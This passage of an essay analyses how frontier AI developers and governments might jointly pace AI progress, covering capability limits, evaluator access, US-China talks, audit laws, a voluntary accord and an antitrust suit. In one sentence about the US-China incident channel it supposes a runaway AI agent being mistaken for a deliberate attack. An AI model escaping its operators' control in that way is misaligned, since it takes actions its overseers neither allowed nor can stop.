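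Nobody knows where to set the limit. OpenAI did not predict which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit of 0.70 might come far too late or unnecessarily early. Reuters noted that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). No other developer had publicly agreed to the proposal when it came out.

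Publishing the figures was still useful because it gave OpenAI's competitors a clearer picture of its progress. A company that only wanted to slow down its rivals would have had good reason to keep the figures private. If other developers also published theirs, each would have less reason to suspect that the rest were secretly far ahead.

### Evaluators with limited access

In the model, an outsider who can see unreleased work shortens the delay before a rival notices cheating. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as an example of an evaluator that could do this.

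METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows that such arrangements are still incomplete. According to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic did not let METR examine how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety work, or publish the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. A rival would need both pieces of information to know whether Anthropic was slowing down.

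Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret, because competitors could copy it. But an evaluator could look at everything and tell the other developers only whether the company had kept to the agreed limit. The developers would have to trust the evaluator, and the evaluator would have to be free to report a breach.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but both said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits (announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

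Before a meeting in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release. The aim was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

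None of this slows either country down. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, which is useful however fast models improve. Shared testing methods could matter more for pacing development, since two countries can't agree to stop at a dangerous capability if they measure it differently. But neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its developers, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership.

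### Binding laws and the White House accord

A law can make developers hold back even if they don't trust each other. Illinois and California have audit laws for frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws make it easier to check what a developer does, and they apply the same duties to its competitors, but they don't limit how fast anyone may advance.

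The EU has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market if it poses a serious risk. These powers also cover foreign developers that sell in Europe. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The model gives a rough idea of whether a fine of that size would be enough. At a risk of 2% a year, racing is worth 14.3 and pacing 10, so a government would have to take about 30% of a racing firm's profits every year to make pacing equally attractive. If profits are 10% of revenue, that is 3% of revenue, which is the EU's maximum fine. A developer with a higher profit margin could pay the maximum every year and still do better by racing, so the power to withdraw its model from the market would deter it more than the fine. But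 racing is not an offence under the AI Act, so neither penalty would apply to a developer that only moved fast.

Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Altman has suggested using the accord to discuss limits based on perplexity.

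A voluntary accord, in which companies make a public promise that an auditor checks, could be enough if they would rather hold back provided the others do too. If they would rather race, they will drop the promise when it becomes expensive. A law is safer because it works in either case, though it takes longer to pass and is harder to correct if it sets the wrong standard.

The American government can already hold back individual models without a new law. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, but Fortune described the underlying policy as having few rules and little transparency. Developers can't rely on the government to restrain their rivals this way, because they don't know when it will intervene or against whom.

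### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would handicap newer rivals. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz. The worry is reasonable. If complying with a law cost every AI company $10 million a year, a company with $70 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but one with $200 million would spend 5% of its revenue. Industry-wide rules would burden smaller companies such as Cohere or Perplexity (the search company, not the measure) much more heavily.

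Amodei's answer is to apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. That spares most small companies, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a challenger would face the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

The design of a limit matters more here than who proposes it. A rule that made every developer progress at half its usual speed would keep the current leaders in front. A ceiling on capability would let the others catch up, because it would stop whoever reached it first. In the model, too, joint pacing begins only after the follower has drawn level. A leader trying to protect its position would therefore be unwise to ask for a ceiling, unless it expected its challengers to fail to reach that ceiling. A waiting period falls somewhere in between. A company would have to wait each time it trained a much more capable model, which would mostly affect the leaders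 but could also delay a challenger near the frontier.

### The antitrust suit

Developers that sincerely want to slow down together may not be allowed to agree on it. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published his essay. They also say the coordination began months earlier and point to the employees' statement.

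The plaintiffs oppose competitors deciding among themselves that "competition is too dangerous". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reported.

American courts have rejected that kind of argument before. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

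It is much less clear that the AI companies agreed on anything. Praising an essay in public isn't a commitment to slow down, and Altman's only specific promise was to let evaluators in. An explicit deal to stop at a certain perplexity would be easier to challenge.

The law also has a good economic reason to be suspicious. In the model, two firms hold back because each expects the other to retaliate if it speeds up, which is also what keeps price-fixing cartels together. The translation agencies described earlier might agree not to buy an LLM because it could poison patients or because they would rather not compete, and an outsider would see the same agreement either way.

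Amodei recognised the problem in his essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. That would let developers share warnings and test results. A waiver broad enough to cover limits on progress would need more supervision. For instance, an agency could approve each limit and let it expire unless the companies show that the danger remains. Setting the limit by law would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

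### Those who want more, and those outside the deal

Some critics think pacing is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He and these critics disagree largely about $g$, the speed at which safety improves. Amodei believes researchers can learn a lot from current models if they have time. If he is wrong and $g$ is close to zero, pacing AI development would mean all but stopping it.

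Firms would be much less willing to do that. With $g$ near zero and the other numbers as before, pacing is worth only 6.7, and racing is worth more unless the yearly risk exceeds 10%. So if safety research makes little progress, a voluntary slowdown is unlikely to last, and only something like a ban would work.

Developers and countries that stay out of a deal also limit what it can achieve. The danger depends on the most advanced model in the world, no matter who owns it. Suppose the members of a deal advance at half speed while an outsider starts seven months behind and advances at full speed. The outsider gains half a month on them every month and catches up after 14 months. From then on, the members give up profits without reducing the danger, so they have no reason to keep holding back.

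Fourteen months would still be useful if safety research advanced enough in that time. The members could have longer, because Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models and would slow down too if there were less to copy. Amodei wants to gain more time by restricting China's access to chips, and he backs three bills in Congress to do this. A domestic outsider is easier to deal with because a law can cover it whether or not it agrees. A foreign outsider must either want to join or be unable to catch up, and measures that keep it from catching up make it less likely to join.
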